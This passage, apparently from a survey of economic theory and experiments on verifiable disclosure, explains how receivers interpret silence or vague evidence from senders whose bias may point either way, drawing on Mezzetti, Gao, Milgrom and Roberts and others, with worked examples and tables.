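In other sessions the sender drew 10 or 50 balls and could show only one or three. Senders rarely left a space empty, but they picked the balls that suited them. Receivers overestimated the probability of a red urn by about 5 to 12 percentage points. On average, receivers who saw an A put this probability at 82% when it was the only ball drawn and at 64% when the sender had picked it from 50. If every sender showed the best available ball, an A picked from 50 would be almost worthless as evidence, because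 nearly any 50 balls include one, and the right answer would be about 50%.

However, Farina and colleagues identified a minority of senders who showed their best balls when the urn was red but avoided showing misleading ones when it was yellow. This group made up 9% of senders when they could show three balls out of 10, and 17% when they could show three out of 50. They earned less than senders who always picked the best balls. So even when the payoffs gave every sender an incentive to push receivers in the same direction, receivers could not be sure that every sender was doing so.

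Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, tested whether receivers reverse their inference when the sender's known bias is reversed. The sender knew a rank and could name any set of ranks that included the true one. In some sessions the sender wanted the receiver to guess a good rank, and in others a poor one. Subjects played 2,000 games in total, across four versions, and got no feedback between rounds.

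When the rank had no personal meaning, receivers were almost equally skeptical in both directions. They were slightly less skeptical when the sender wanted a lower number, which Hagenbach and Saucet attribute to a more complicated payoff rule. People who know which way the sender is biased can therefore be skeptical in either direction, like the buyer and the tax assessor.

In the other two versions, the rank reflected the receiver's own performance on an IQ test. Receivers were significantly less skeptical when the skeptical reading implied that they had done badly, but no more skeptical than usual when it implied that they had done well. Weak skepticism therefore comes partly from reluctance to accept unwelcome conclusions, and not only from a failure of reasoning.

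### Recommendations without proof

In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh varied whether receivers knew the sender's incentive, but their senders could lie. In a typical case, a salesperson recommends one of two products to a customer, who can also buy neither. The salesperson knows which product is better and may earn a higher commission on one of them.

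When receivers knew which option paid the expert more, they were less likely to accept a recommendation for it, and they discounted that recommendation slightly more than they needed to. When they did not know whether the expert had this incentive, biased experts lied more often. Experts with equal incentives tended to recommend the other option, even when it was worse, because that recommendation looked less suspicious. Receivers did not appear to discount that recommendation enough.

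This suggests that people correct better for a bias they know about than for one they only suspect. The evidence about silence is indirect, because the experts had no proof to withhold and receivers were unsure whether the experts were biased, rather than in which direction.

### Comparing the cost of the two problems

Jin and colleagues used the five-quality game, so we can roughly compare the error from weak skepticism with the error from not knowing which way the sender is biased. A receiver who learns nothing guesses 3 and has an expected squared error of 2. If every receiver in the experiment had guessed 2.2 after silence and correctly after a report, the expected squared error would have been between 0.26 and 0.51, given how often senders reported each number. The actual error was higher because individual guesses varied.

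Now suppose the players are perfectly rational and the sender can prove the exact quality, but the sender may be either a seller or a taxpayer, as in the homeowner example. The table gives the expected squared error for three levels of doubt.

| Situation | Expected squared error | Share of the error with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Known direction, behavior of real subjects | 0.26 to 0.51 | 13% to 25% |
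| 1% chance of a taxpayer, rational players | 0.06 | 3% |
| 10% chance of a taxpayer, rational players | 0.45 | 22% |
| 50% chance of a taxpayer, rational players | 1.00 | 50% |

By this measure, the weak skepticism of real subjects does about as much harm as a 10% doubt about which way the sender is biased. It does far more harm than a 1% doubt and far less than complete uncertainty.

If sellers and taxpayers are equally likely, the rational estimate after silence is 3. A naive receiver, who infers nothing from silence, also guesses 3 and so loses nothing. A receiver who applies the usual skepticism toward sellers and reads every silence as quality 1 does much worse, because all taxpayers of quality 2 or more then stay silent. The expected squared error rises to 3, one and a half times that of a receiver who never learns anything.

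## Experts who may be biased either way (2020–2025)

A homeowner who is either selling a house or disputing a tax bill has one of two extreme motives. Most advisers want something closer to the truth, and their biases vary in size as well as direction. Mezzetti describes a rating agency that finds bad news about a large company. The agency can report the news to protect its reputation, or play it down in the hope of repeat business from the company. Investors cannot easily tell which motive is stronger.

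Mezzetti's *Manipulative Disclosure*, a 2020 working paper that appeared in a new version in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2025, studies how far an expert who may be biased either way can move a decision by being vague. Gao (2024), in the thesis chapter *Nondisclosure with Conflicting Motives*, studies which facts experts hide when their only choice is to show their evidence or withhold it.

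### An expert who can choose how vague to be

Suppose a mayor must set a budget for repairing a bridge that an engineer has surveyed. The repair needs t million dollars, and the mayor wants the budget a to equal t. The engineer wants t + b, where b is the engineer's bias. Some engineers want to spend more than necessary and others less. In Mezzetti's model, the mayor's payoff is −(a − t)² and the engineer's is −(a − t − b)². The engineer knows both t and b, while the mayor knows only how likely each combination is.

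The engineer can prove any interval that contains t, but cannot prove b. If the repair needs 9 million, the engineer can prove "exactly 9" by releasing the whole survey, or might prove "9 to 11" or "5 to 20" by releasing parts of it. The engineer can also stay silent. After any reported interval, the mayor sets the budget to the average repair cost among the engineers who would report that interval.

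In the first case, the mayor knows that b is never negative, but not how large it is. Disclosure then unravels as it did for the seller, because no engineer accepts a budget below t and the mayor is right on average. This argument does not depend on the size of the bias, so Mezzetti concludes that knowing the direction of the bias is as good for the receiver as knowing it exactly.

### Why some experts get exactly what they want

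Now suppose that b may be positive or negative, and that an engineer reports "9 to 11". The mayor has to choose a budget in that range, say 10.2. This is the ideal budget for an engineer who faces a cost of 9.5 and has a bias of 0.7, and also for one who faces a cost of 10.8 and has a bias of −0.6. Both can truthfully report "9 to 11". Whatever budget the mayor chooses after hearing an interval, it is ideal for some engineers who could truthfully report that interval.

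Only engineers whose cost and bias add up to exactly 10.2 get their ideal from that answer, so it does not yet show that getting the ideal is common. Mezzetti proves that engineers who get their ideal make up more than a negligible share of all engineers. The proof compares engineers who face the same cost and can therefore send the same intervals. As the bias moves away from zero, the budget either follows the engineer's ideal or stays where it is. An unbiased engineer always gets t, so if almost nobody got their ideal, all engineers with small biases would also get t. But some of them would then do better by reporting a short interval around t, because the mayor's answer would be exactly what they want.

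The result holds for any distribution of costs and biases in which every combination is possible, even if engineers who face high costs tend to have different biases from those who face low costs.

For a given cost, only engineers with moderate biases get their ideal budget. An engineer with a more extreme bias gets the same budget as the most biased engineer in that direction who still gets their ideal. The mayor generally ends up with the right budget only if the engineer is unbiased, except at the ends of the range of possible costs. If no repair can need more than 20 million, an engineer who faces a cost of exactly 20 million and wants more still gets 20 million, because no report could justify a higher budget.

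### Pairing opposite experts

To measure how much the mayor loses, Mezzetti simplifies the model. Costs have no upper or lower limit, and every cost is equally likely. No true probability distribution works this way, but the assumption approximates a case where the mayor's uncertainty about the cost is much larger than the bias. The bias is uniformly distributed and unrelated to the cost.

Let the bias lie between −1 and 1. An engineer who faces a cost of 9 and has a bias of 1 wants a budget of 10. So does an engineer who faces a cost of 11 and has a bias of −1. Suppose these two types are equally likely, and that both report "9 to 11" and nobody else does. The mayor then sets the budget at 10, the budget both engineers want.

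Every engineer has a partner like this. An engineer with cost t and bias b is paired with one who has cost t + 2b and bias −b, and both report the interval between the two costs. The mayor sets the budget at the midpoint, t + b. Every engineer gets their ideal budget, so none has a reason to report anything else. The mayor's budget is wrong by the size of the bias, which averages half a million dollars.

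The mayor is right on average after every report, but one bridge gets a million dollars too much and the other a million too little.

In this symmetric case, the engineers could name the budget they want without proving anything, and the mayor would follow the advice, because the average cost among engineers who want 10 million is 10 million. Mezzetti notes that this is an exception. If costs have limits and experts can prove nothing, they can convey only broad categories, and almost none of them gets exactly what they want.

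### When one direction is more likely

Suppose that the bias lies between −1 and 2. Engineers with a bias above 1 are no longer matched by engineers with the opposite bias. If all engineers who wanted 10 million sent the same report, the average cost among them would be 9.5 million, so the mayor would set the budget at 9.5 million.

In Mezzetti's equilibrium, engineers with a bias up to a cut-off b* get their ideal, and those with a larger bias raise the budget by only b*. For the mayor's answers to be right on average, the upward and downward errors have to cancel out. The cut-off is therefore the value at which the average of min(b, b*) is zero. For biases between −1 and 2, this gives

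b*² − 4b* + 1 = 0, so b* = 2 − √3, or about 0.27.

For example, all engineers who face a cost of 10 and have a bias above 0.27 report the interval "10 to 11.27". They make up 58% of the engineers who report it. The other 42% want a budget of exactly 10.27 and face costs spread evenly between 10 and 11.27. The average cost across the whole group is 10.27, so the mayor sets that budget.

An engineer who faces a cost of 10 and wants 12 would like to send a report that leads to a higher budget. But every such report starts above 10, so it would be false, and engineers can only report what they can prove. If they could lie, those with large upward biases would all name higher costs.

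About 42% of all engineers get their ideal, and the mayor's average error falls from a half to a third of a million dollars. The table adds two other ranges of bias, and its last two columns give average distances in millions of dollars.

| Range of bias | Cut-off b* | Experts who get their ideal | Receiver's distance from the truth | Expert's distance from their ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
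| −1 to 2 | 0.27 | 42% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.09 | 29% | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

In the first, third and last rows, the range of biases has the same width, but their direction becomes more predictable. As the average bias rises from 0 to 1, the mayor's error falls to zero. Mezzetti finds that, for a given spread, a higher average bias always helps the receiver and hurts the expert. For a given average, a wider spread hurts the receiver and leaves the expert's average loss unchanged.

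On at least one side, every engineer must get their ideal budget. Suppose some engineers on both sides did not, with upward-biased engineers able to raise the budget by at most 0.3 million and downward-biased ones able to lower it by at most 0.4 million. Engineers on both sides could then report an interval one million wide. Any answer to that report would be either more than 0.3 million above the bottom of the interval or more than 0.4 million below the top. In the first case, an upward-biased engineer whose cost was slightly more than 0.3 million below the answer would gain by sending the report. In the second, a downward-biased engineer would gain in the same way. When most biases are positive, the rarer, downward-biased engineers therefore all get their ideal budget.

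### A large known bias and a small unknown one

In this model, a large bias in a known direction is safer than a small one in an unknown direction. An engineer who always wants to spend 10 million dollars too much does no harm if the mayor knows the direction, while one whose bias lies anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 causes an average error of 0.05 million dollars.

The size of the bias still matters when the receiver is only nearly sure of the direction. If the average bias is not negative, the receiver's average distance from the truth is

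2 × the average of max(−b, 0).

Only downward biases enter this formula, so larger upward biases don't increase the error. Suppose that 99% of engineers want 10 million too much and 1% want 10 million too little. The 1% get the full 10 million reduction they want, while the others each raise the budget by about 0.1 million. The average error is 0.2 million, four times as large as with biases between −0.1 and 0.1. A mayor should prefer the engineer with the large bias only if the chance of being wrong about its direction is small enough.

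Mezzetti advises experts to be "poker faced" and decision makers to look for experts with a strong bias in a clear direction. The paper offers the US case for invading Iraq as a suggestive example. In 2003 the Bush administration sent Colin Powell, rather than Dick Cheney or Donald Rumsfeld, to present its evidence about weapons to the United Nations. Cheney and Rumsfeld were known as hawks and Powell as a moderate, so the audience was less sure that Powell would select evidence in favor of war. But the audience may just have thought Powell more honest, which would explain the choice without this model. Mezzetti also suggests that partnerships of experts may gain from members with diverse backgrounds, because clients then find it harder to tell which way the firm leans.

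### How much depends on uniform distributions

The exact figures in the table depend on biases being uniformly distributed, but the formula for the receiver's error holds for any distribution of biases with an average of zero or more, as long as the bias is unrelated to the cost and all costs are equally likely. The formula follows from the requirement that errors cancel out.

The assumption about costs matters more, because pairing opposite experts gives everyone their ideal only if the partners are equally likely. Suppose that a cost of 9 million is twice as likely as a cost of 11 million, and that biases of 1 and −1 are equally likely. If only these two engineers report "9 to 11", the mayor should answer with 9.67 rather than 10. The upward-biased engineer then gets only part of the increase they want. The downward-biased engineer would get a larger decrease than they want, and might do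 better with a different report.

Limits on the state also change the result. If no repair can need less than 5 million, a downward-biased engineer who faces a cost near 5 million can lower the budget only a little, because the upward-biased partners would have to face even lower costs and there are few of them. Away from both ends of the range, the pairing works as before. The wider the range of possible costs, the smaller the share of engineers near an end, so Mezzetti concludes that experts gain when the decision maker is less familiar with the problem. The working paper also gives formulas for the cut-offs near the ends, but the exact values are unreliable because the formulas weight the experts who share a report as though the cut-off were the same at every cost, when it changes with the cost.

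In the version published in 2025, Mezzetti describes the pattern more generally. It depends on the weighted mass of the upward- and downward-biased experts who share an ideal action. All experts on the side with less weighted mass get their ideal. On the other side, some do, and the rest move the action only part of the way. The bridge model fits this description if we weight each engineer by the size of their bias. When biases lie between −1 and 2, the downward side has less weight, so all downward-biased engineers get their ideal. The downward side is also lighter among engineers who want 10 when a cost of 9 is more likely than a cost of 11. The published result keeps the main finding that experts move the decision in the direction they want, but it doesn't suggest that all of them usually get their ideal.

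### An expert who can only show or hide

In Gao's model, the sender can show a signal or withhold it, but cannot report an interval containing it. The receiver therefore takes the same action whenever a signal is withheld, whatever it contains and whoever is withholding it.

Since the action after silence lies between the lowest and highest actions that a signal could bring, some signal, which we can call the center, would lead to exactly that action if the sender showed it. A sender who wants a higher action than silence brings will hide a signal just below the center, because showing it would lower the action, and a sender who wants a lower action will hide one just above it. This is Gao's version of bidirectional pooling. The only sender who might never hide a signal is one who, at the center, wants exactly the action that silence brings.

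### Who hides more

The claim that senders with stronger motives hide more of the evidence against them requires a single-crossing condition. Gao's condition compares senders with different motives who have seen the same signal, whereas Seidmann and Winter's compared senders in different states. Under Gao's condition, if one sender prefers the higher of two actions, every sender with a higher motive must prefer it too. Then, if a sender hides a signal above the center, so does every sender who wants a lower action. Below the center, the same holds for senders who want a higher action.

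Ranking senders by their ideal actions is not enough to predict which of them will show a signal. Suppose that showing a signal leads to an action of 1 and hiding it leads to 0. A sender who wants 0.4 and dislikes errors equally in both directions hides it. Another sender wants 0.3, but dislikes an action that is too low three times as much as one that is too high. That sender's loss is 0.9 from an action of 0 and 0.7 from an action of 1, so they show the signal. Single crossing rules out cases like this, where the sender who wants the lower action shows a signal that the other sender hides.

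Single crossing shows only which senders hide a given signal. To find which signals a given sender hides, Gao uses a break-even point, which is the furthest silence could move the receiver's action from the truth before the sender would rather have shown the signal. As in Mathis's conditions, if the sender dislikes errors equally in both directions, the break-even point is twice the sender's ideal action minus the action that the signal would bring.

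The sender hides the signal if the receiver's action after silence lies between the truth and this break-even action. The sender shows it if silence would move the receiver in the wrong direction, or too far in the right one.

### The journalist and the voter

Gao's main example is the journalist with a private stake in government spending. The state t is equally likely to be anywhere between −1, which calls for austerity, and 1, which calls for expansion. The journalist has a briefing about t and wants spending of t + x, where the stake x is also equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The voter knows neither t nor x and wants spending of ct, so c measures how strongly the voter responds to the facts compared with the journalist. Gao allows the briefing to be noisy, but the figures here are for a briefing that reveals t exactly.

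Positive and negative stakes are equally likely, so there is an equilibrium in which the voter responds to silence by choosing 0. The journalist's break-even action is then (2 − c)t + 2x, which rises with t if c is below 2 and falls if c is above 2.

When c = 1, the voter and the journalist respond equally strongly, and the stake is simply the bias. A journalist with a stake of 0.25 publishes all evidence for higher spending. If t is −0.4, the journalist wants −0.15, which is closer to 0, the result of silence, than to −0.4, and so hides the briefing. If t is −0.6, the journalist wants −0.35, which is closer to −0.6 than to 0, and so publishes it. This journalist hides only evidence between −0.5 and 0. In general, journalists hide contrary evidence that is less than twice as large as their stake, so those with no stake hide nothing and those with large stakes hide all contrary evidence.

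Now let c = 3, so the voter responds three times as strongly. The same journalist publishes only evidence between 0 and 0.5. They hide all evidence for lower spending because it would push the voter much too far down. If t is 0.4, the journalist wants 0.65. Publishing leads to 1.2 and silence to 0, so publishing gets slightly closer and the journalist publishes. If t is 0.6, the journalist wants 0.85, but publishing leads to 1.8. Silence is closer, so they hide the evidence. A journalist with no stake publishes nothing, and only those with a stake of at least 0.5 in either direction publish all the evidence in their favor.

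When c is exactly 2, all journalists with a stake publish the evidence that supports it and hide the rest. The next table compares the three cases in the equilibrium where silence leads to 0.

| Voter's sensitivity (c) | Briefings hidden | Chance that a journalist hides very minor news | Chance that a journalist hides the biggest news | Voter's expected loss, as a share of the loss with no information |
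|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 50% | 25% | 31% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 50% | 75% | 69% |

Minor news is equally likely to stay hidden in all three cases, because it contradicts about half of all stakes. The cases differ in what happens to big news. When journalists respond to news as strongly as the voter does, most agree that big news should come out, even if it contradicts their stake. When they respond much less strongly, most fear that the voter will overreact.

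A sender who wants the same action whatever the facts are is an extreme case of the second kind. Suppose the voter chooses 0 after silence and otherwise matches the evidence exactly. A lobbyist who always wants 0.3 shows evidence between 0 and 0.6 and hides the rest, because it would leave the voter further from 0.3 than silence would. Gao expects this pattern from lobbyists and strict ideologues. If a sender's break-even point rises over some signals and falls over others, the sender may hide several separate ranges.

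When c is 2 or more, the equilibrium in which silence leads to 0 is not the only one, although Gao describes it as unique for every value of c. Suppose that c is 3, and that the voter reads silence as t = 1 and chooses 3. No journalist then gains by staying silent. The one who comes closest to gaining has a stake of 1 and learns that t is −1. They want 0, which is equally far from −3 and 3, so they are willing to publish. Full disclosure is therefore also an equilibrium, even though the voter does not know which way the journalist leans. Gao's general theorem does not rule it out, because the theorem assumes that some senders want more than the receiver would ever choose. Here no journalist wants more than 2, while the voter might choose 3. But full disclosure would fail if some stakes were even slightly above 1, because journalists with those stakes would hide the worst news for their side.

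### Whether diverse motives help

A wider range of motives can make senders either more or less forthcoming. If the range of stakes widens from ±0.5 to ±1, the share of hidden briefings rises from 25% to 37.5% when c is 1, because journalists with large stakes hide the most. When c is 3, the share falls from 75% to 62.5%, because only journalists with large stakes are willing to publish big news.

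Gao relates this to two common views about polarization. One is that people with extreme views damage public discussion by leaving out facts that do not suit them. The other is that unwelcome truths come out only if someone has a strong interest in publicizing them. Each view is right in one of the two cases, depending on how strongly the audience responds to the facts compared with how strongly the people who hold the evidence do.

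The same distinction applies to the owners of news outlets. If owners have different biases but want the audience to follow the facts, their outlets should carry the same major stories and leave out different minor details. If owners want the audience to hold a particular view whatever the facts, they should avoid major stories and choose among minor ones. Gao cites studies showing that coverage changes with ownership in ways that fit a change of agenda, but these studies do not test which pattern is more common.

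### Why one silence does less harm than many intervals

When the two sides respond equally strongly to the facts, each sender in both models wants the decision to equal the state plus a bias, and senders with opposite motives and opposite evidence send the same message. But the models differ in how often the receiver learns the truth. In Gao's example with c = 1, the voter sees the exact evidence in 62.5% of cases. In Mezzetti's model, experts almost always move the decision at least slightly.

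The difference comes from the messages that experts can send. Like Li and Liu's experts, a sender who can only show or hide the state gains from silence only if the state is close to the one action the receiver takes after silence. If the state is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and the bias between −0.1 and 0.1, such senders stay silent just 5% of the time, and the receiver's action is on average about 0.003 away from the state.

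If senders can report any interval, they no longer depend on one action. For every state, some interval leads the receiver to an action close to the state and in the direction the sender wants. Away from the ends of the range, the average distance in Mezzetti's equilibrium is 0.05, fifteen times as large. The receiver is worse off when senders can report intervals, even though every interval is true and rules out more than silence does. The same intervals do no harm when the receiver knows the direction of the bias.

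Gao suggests future work on evidence that can be divided into parts. Mezzetti's model suggests that dividing it can greatly increase what an expert with an unknown motive can achieve. But the two models also differ in other ways. Mezzetti assumes that experts respond to the state as strongly as the receiver does, apart from a bias that may vary with the state, and that losses equal squared distances. The model therefore does not distinguish senders who hide minor news from those who hide big news. Gao allows other kinds of preferences, but not partial disclosure.

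### Telling the explanations apart

The journalist example shows the same two patterns that Hummel and colleagues found for managers who may be uninformed. Gao notes that a receiver can be unsure of both the sender's motive and whether the sender is informed. Uninformed senders change what the receiver does after silence, but informed senders still stay silent when that is better for them than telling the truth.

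Hummel and colleagues suggest a test of their model. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 were meant to bring American managers' interests closer to those of investors. If the laws succeeded, managers should have disclosed very bad news more often afterward. But Gao's model predicts the same if investors are unsure of managers' motives, because managers who respond more strongly to a firm's true value are less inclined to hide big news.

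Moderately good news would be a better test. If investors know that managers want a price somewhat above the firm's true value, a manager has no reason to hide news that would raise the price slightly. But if some managers want a lower price and investors cannot tell which ones, those managers will hide such news.

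## What a receiver can do about an unknown motive

In the Hidden Bias example, the receiver could threaten to keep the status quo if the sender stayed silent. The appraiser has no such threat, because no response to silence would displease every owner. But the appraiser may be able to ask someone else who knows the house, find out what the owner wants, or rely on a law that forbids silence.

### Asking senders who disagree

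Courts hear both sides of a case partly in the belief that each side will reveal what the other leaves out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when this belief is justified. A sophisticated receiver who knows what a single sender wants may not need competition, because skepticism is enough. If the receiver doesn't know what the sender wants, competition does not generally solve the problem, but it can if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarize the condition in *Competition in Persuasion*: full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in every state, some sender wants the receiver to know that state.

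Suppose one spouse in a divorce will keep the house and buy out the other. The spouse keeping the house wants a low valuation, and the other wants a high one. Both can prove the value, but the appraiser does not know which of them is keeping the house. Let m be the appraiser's estimate if both stay silent. If the house is worth more than m, the spouse who wants a high valuation proves the value, and if it is worth less, the other spouse does. This works for any m, so the appraiser does not have to draw the right inference from silence or know which spouse wants which valuation.

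A receiver can learn the truth from opposed senders even if they cannot prove exact values. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) studies senders who speak in turn and can prove only some of what they know. It shows that surprisingly little proof is enough for full revelation if the receiver knows that the senders' preferences conflict. As Mathis describes Lipman and Seppi's rule, the receiver believes any claim that no other sender refutes.

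Suppose the house is worth 0.6, and the spouse who wants a high estimate speaks first and claims 0.7. The other spouse can refute this with any evidence that rules out 0.7. The appraiser then believes the second spouse, who will not name a figure above 0.6 and may name a much lower one. The first spouse therefore does better by claiming 0.6, which nobody can refute. With only one sender, nobody can correct a false claim.

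### Senders who may turn out to agree

The appraiser may not know whether the senders disagree. Suppose n people, such as the owner, a builder and a former tenant, know the value of the house and can prove it. Each wants a high estimate with probability p and a low one with probability q = 1 − p, independently of the others. They decide at the same time whether to disclose the value.

One disclosure is enough to reveal the value. A value below m therefore stays hidden only if all n people want a high estimate, which has probability pⁿ. A value above m stays hidden only if they all want a low one, which has probability qⁿ. The balance from the case of a single owner becomes

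pⁿm² = qⁿ(1 − m)²,

and the probability that everyone stays silent is

√(pⁿqⁿ) = (pq)^(n/2).

The table shows how quickly extra senders help. The error is the expected squared error as a share of its level with no information.

| Number of senders | Everyone silent, p = 0.5 | Error, p = 0.5 | Everyone silent, p = 0.9 | Error, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 9% | 3.2% |
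| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

A second sender also removes the square root that made small doubts matter so much. The appraiser now needs to be only 99% sure of the motive to get silence down to 1%, rather than 99.99% sure as with one sender.

These figures assume that people stay silent whenever silence might help them. In another equilibrium, everyone always discloses, because one person's silence cannot keep the value hidden. That equilibrium is fragile, because a person with an unwelcome fact loses nothing by staying silent and gains if the others also stay silent.

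The figures also depend on the senders' motives being independent. If all the senders share one motive, they all want to hide the same values, and the appraiser learns no more from ten of them than from one. Even partial agreement removes much of the benefit of adding senders. Suppose that p is 0.9 and that half the time the second sender has the same motive as the first, perhaps because the same firm employs them both. The probability that both stay silent is then 22%, much closer to the 30% for a single sender than to the 9% for two independent ones.

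Extra senders help much less if, like Wolinsky's sender, they can prove only that the value is at least some amount. A sender who wants a low estimate then has nothing useful to show, so a high value is revealed only if at least one sender wants a high estimate. If each sender has a 99% chance of wanting a low estimate, the probability that nobody gives an informative report is 99.5% with one sender and still 95% with ten. If senders could prove exact values, having two would reduce that probability to 1%.

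### When a second sender makes the first say less

Disclosure can also be costly. A company in a lawsuit pays lawyers to sort and redact documents, and a drinks company that publishes its ingredients may give away a recipe. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study how such costs change the effect of adding senders. In their model, the receiver wants to know whether a statement is true. Each sender may have a separate piece of evidence, and wants the receiver to think the statement is either more or less likely to be true. The receiver knows which way each sender is biased, but not whether a silent sender has any evidence.

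If disclosure is free, a second sender does not change what the first discloses, because each tries to make the best possible impression with their own message, whatever the other does. If disclosure is costly, adding a second sender makes the first disclose less. A sender who is just willing to pay the cost must have more favorable evidence than the receiver would infer from silence. This sender expects the other's message, on average, to move the receiver's belief toward what the evidence supports. The sender therefore expects silence to do less damage than it would without a second sender, and stays silent to save the cost. If the second sender were certain to settle the question, the first would never pay to disclose.

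A receiver who consults a second sender gains that sender's evidence but loses some of the first's, and can be worse off overall. Kartik and colleagues show that this can happen even if the two senders have opposite biases, because it does not depend on one sender leaving another with the same goal to provide the evidence. They see this as a reason to be cautious about claims that adversarial legal procedures bring out more information.

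If concealment carries a penalty instead, for example because auditors may discover it, the effect reverses. A sender who is only just willing to conceal has worse evidence than silence suggests, and expects the second sender's message to make this clearer to the receiver. The first sender therefore discloses more, and the receiver always gains from an extra sender. A receiver who plans to consult several senders has more reason to penalize concealment, since the penalty and the extra senders reinforce each other.

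### Revealing the motive

Many regulators require advisers to disclose their conflicts of interest. The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act, for example, makes physicians' financial ties to drug and device makers public. Revealing a sender's motive may help a receiver interpret silence, but it can do harm when the sender cannot prove anything.

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared experts who must reveal their bias with experts who need not, in a model where messages cannot be verified. They found that in many cases both the expert and the receiver are better off if the bias stays hidden. But in Mezzetti's model, where experts have verifiable evidence, the receiver learns the whole truth if the direction of the bias is revealed.

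A small example shows why the two models differ. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An expert knows the state and wants the receiver's action to be either 0.1 above or 0.1 below it, with equal odds. Suppose first that the expert can only talk. If the bias is hidden, the expert can name the action they want. A receiver who hears 0.6 knows that the state is 0.5 or 0.7, each equally likely, so 0.6 is the best response. Experts who want less than 0.1 name 0.1, and their states average 0.1, so the receiver can follow this advice too. Similarly, experts who want more than 0.9 name 0.9. Because the receiver follows the advice, the expert has no reason to exaggerate.

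If the receiver learns that the bias is positive, they will subtract 0.1 from the expert's recommendation. The expert will then add 0.1, the receiver will discount further, and precise advice will become impossible. The expert can convey at most whether the state is below or above 0.3.

An expert with proof cannot exaggerate to offset the receiver's discounting, so once the receiver knows the direction of the bias, the expert ends up disclosing everything. The table gives the expected squared error in each case. With no information, it would be 0.083.

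| What the expert can do | Error if the direction is hidden | Error if the direction is revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Talk without proof | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Prove the exact state or stay silent | 0.003 | 0 |

The second row assumes that the expert always knows the state. Li and Liu drop this assumption, and revealing the motive then makes the receiver too suspicious of experts who are silent because they know nothing. For equal odds and a state that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, they calculate that revealing the bias helps only if it exceeds about 0.23 when half of experts are informed, 0.17 when 90% are, and 0.09 when 99% are.

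Revealing the direction of the bias can have a considerable effect on either side of the cut-off. Suppose 90% of experts are informed. If the bias is 0.1 either way, revealing its direction raises the expected squared error by about 30%, from 0.011 to 0.014. If the bias is 0.25, revealing its direction cuts the error from 0.046 to 0.019. The receiver's suspicion helps here because it leaves an expert with a large bias much less room to hide bad news.

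Revealing the motive does the most harm when the two directions of bias are equally likely, because the receiver then learns the most about the motive. The harm also depends on how the states are distributed. Li and Liu give an example in which states near the middle are more common than extreme ones. Revealing a modest bias can then help, because the expert withholds states further out, which occur less often, instead of states near the middle. If the receiver could also check whether the expert was informed, revealing the motive would do no harm in any of these cases, because the receiver would no longer punish ignorance.

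Revealing the motive may also discourage senders from gathering evidence. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) studies a seller who may gain or lose from the sale of a product and can show or withhold evidence of its value. As with the homeowner, revealing the motive leads the seller to show all the evidence they have. But if the seller has to pay for evidence before learning how profitable the product will be, revealing the motive reduces how much evidence they buy.

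The homeowner example shows why. Suppose an owner can pay for a survey before learning whether they will sell the house or dispute a tax bill, which are equally likely. The appraiser can see whether the owner got a survey. Without one, the estimate is 0.5. With one, a seller shows only values above 0.5, which raises the average estimate to 0.625, and a taxpayer shows only values below 0.5, which lowers it to 0.375. The survey is worth 0.125 to the owner in either case.

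If the owner has to reveal the motive, the owner discloses every survey result and the average estimate is 0.5 for both sellers and taxpayers, so the survey is worth nothing to the owner. If it costs 0.1, the owner buys it only when the motive can stay hidden. An appraiser who insists on knowing the motive therefore gets no evidence, and has twice the expected squared error of one who lets it stay hidden.

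Onuchic also considers sellers who commit in advance to a rule about what they will release, as a brokerage firm might do to protect its reputation. Suppose every sale is profitable and bad news loses more customers than equally good news attracts. Releasing research then reduces the firm's sales on average, so a firm that had to reveal its profit on each product would choose to release nothing. If its profits are hidden, the firm has a reason to release some research, because it can steer customers toward its most profitable products by publishing good news about those and bad news about the others. If good news has the stronger effect on sales, having to reveal its profits makes the firm more informative.

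The UK and the Netherlands have removed the motive rather than revealing it, by banning commissions for some types of financial adviser. In Li and Liu's model, this avoids excessive suspicion because an expert with no bias discloses everything they know, so silence can only mean that they know nothing.

### Choosing a sender with a known bias

A receiver who can choose whom to ask can follow Mezzetti's advice and pick a sender whose bias has a clear direction, although senders have reason to keep that direction unclear.

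The direction of the sender's bias also has to match the available evidence. If the only evidence about a house is receipts for improvements, the appraiser should ask someone who wants a high estimate.

Voters may face a similar choice between candidates. *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections* (Kartik and Van Weelden, 2019) models politicians who want voters to think they share the voters' views. If voters are unsure of a politician's views, the politician may distort policy once in office to create this impression. Voters can therefore prefer a candidate who is known to disagree with them to one whose views are sufficiently uncertain, and a candidate may gain by admitting to an unpopular position. The harm here comes from a decision-maker's concern for reputation, whereas in disclosure games it comes from evidence hidden by an adviser.

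### Making disclosure compulsory

A law that forces every sender to disclose would work whatever the sender wanted. Such a law adds nothing in Grossman's model, but it helps when the motive is unknown, provided the penalty for not disclosing is large.

Suppose that sellers and taxpayers are equally likely, and that an owner who hides the value of a house expects to pay a fine, measured in the same units as the estimate. The appraiser still responds to silence with 0.5. With a fine of 0.2, sellers now disclose values between 0.3 and 0.5, and taxpayers disclose values between 0.5 and 0.7, because hiding these values would gain them less than the fine. The share of silent owners falls from 50% to 30%, but the expected squared error falls by only 6%, because the owners who stay silent are those with values furthest from 0.5, who already caused most of the error. Even a fine of 0.4, which leaves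 only 10% of owners silent, removes only about half of the error. Ending silence completely requires a fine of at least 0.5.

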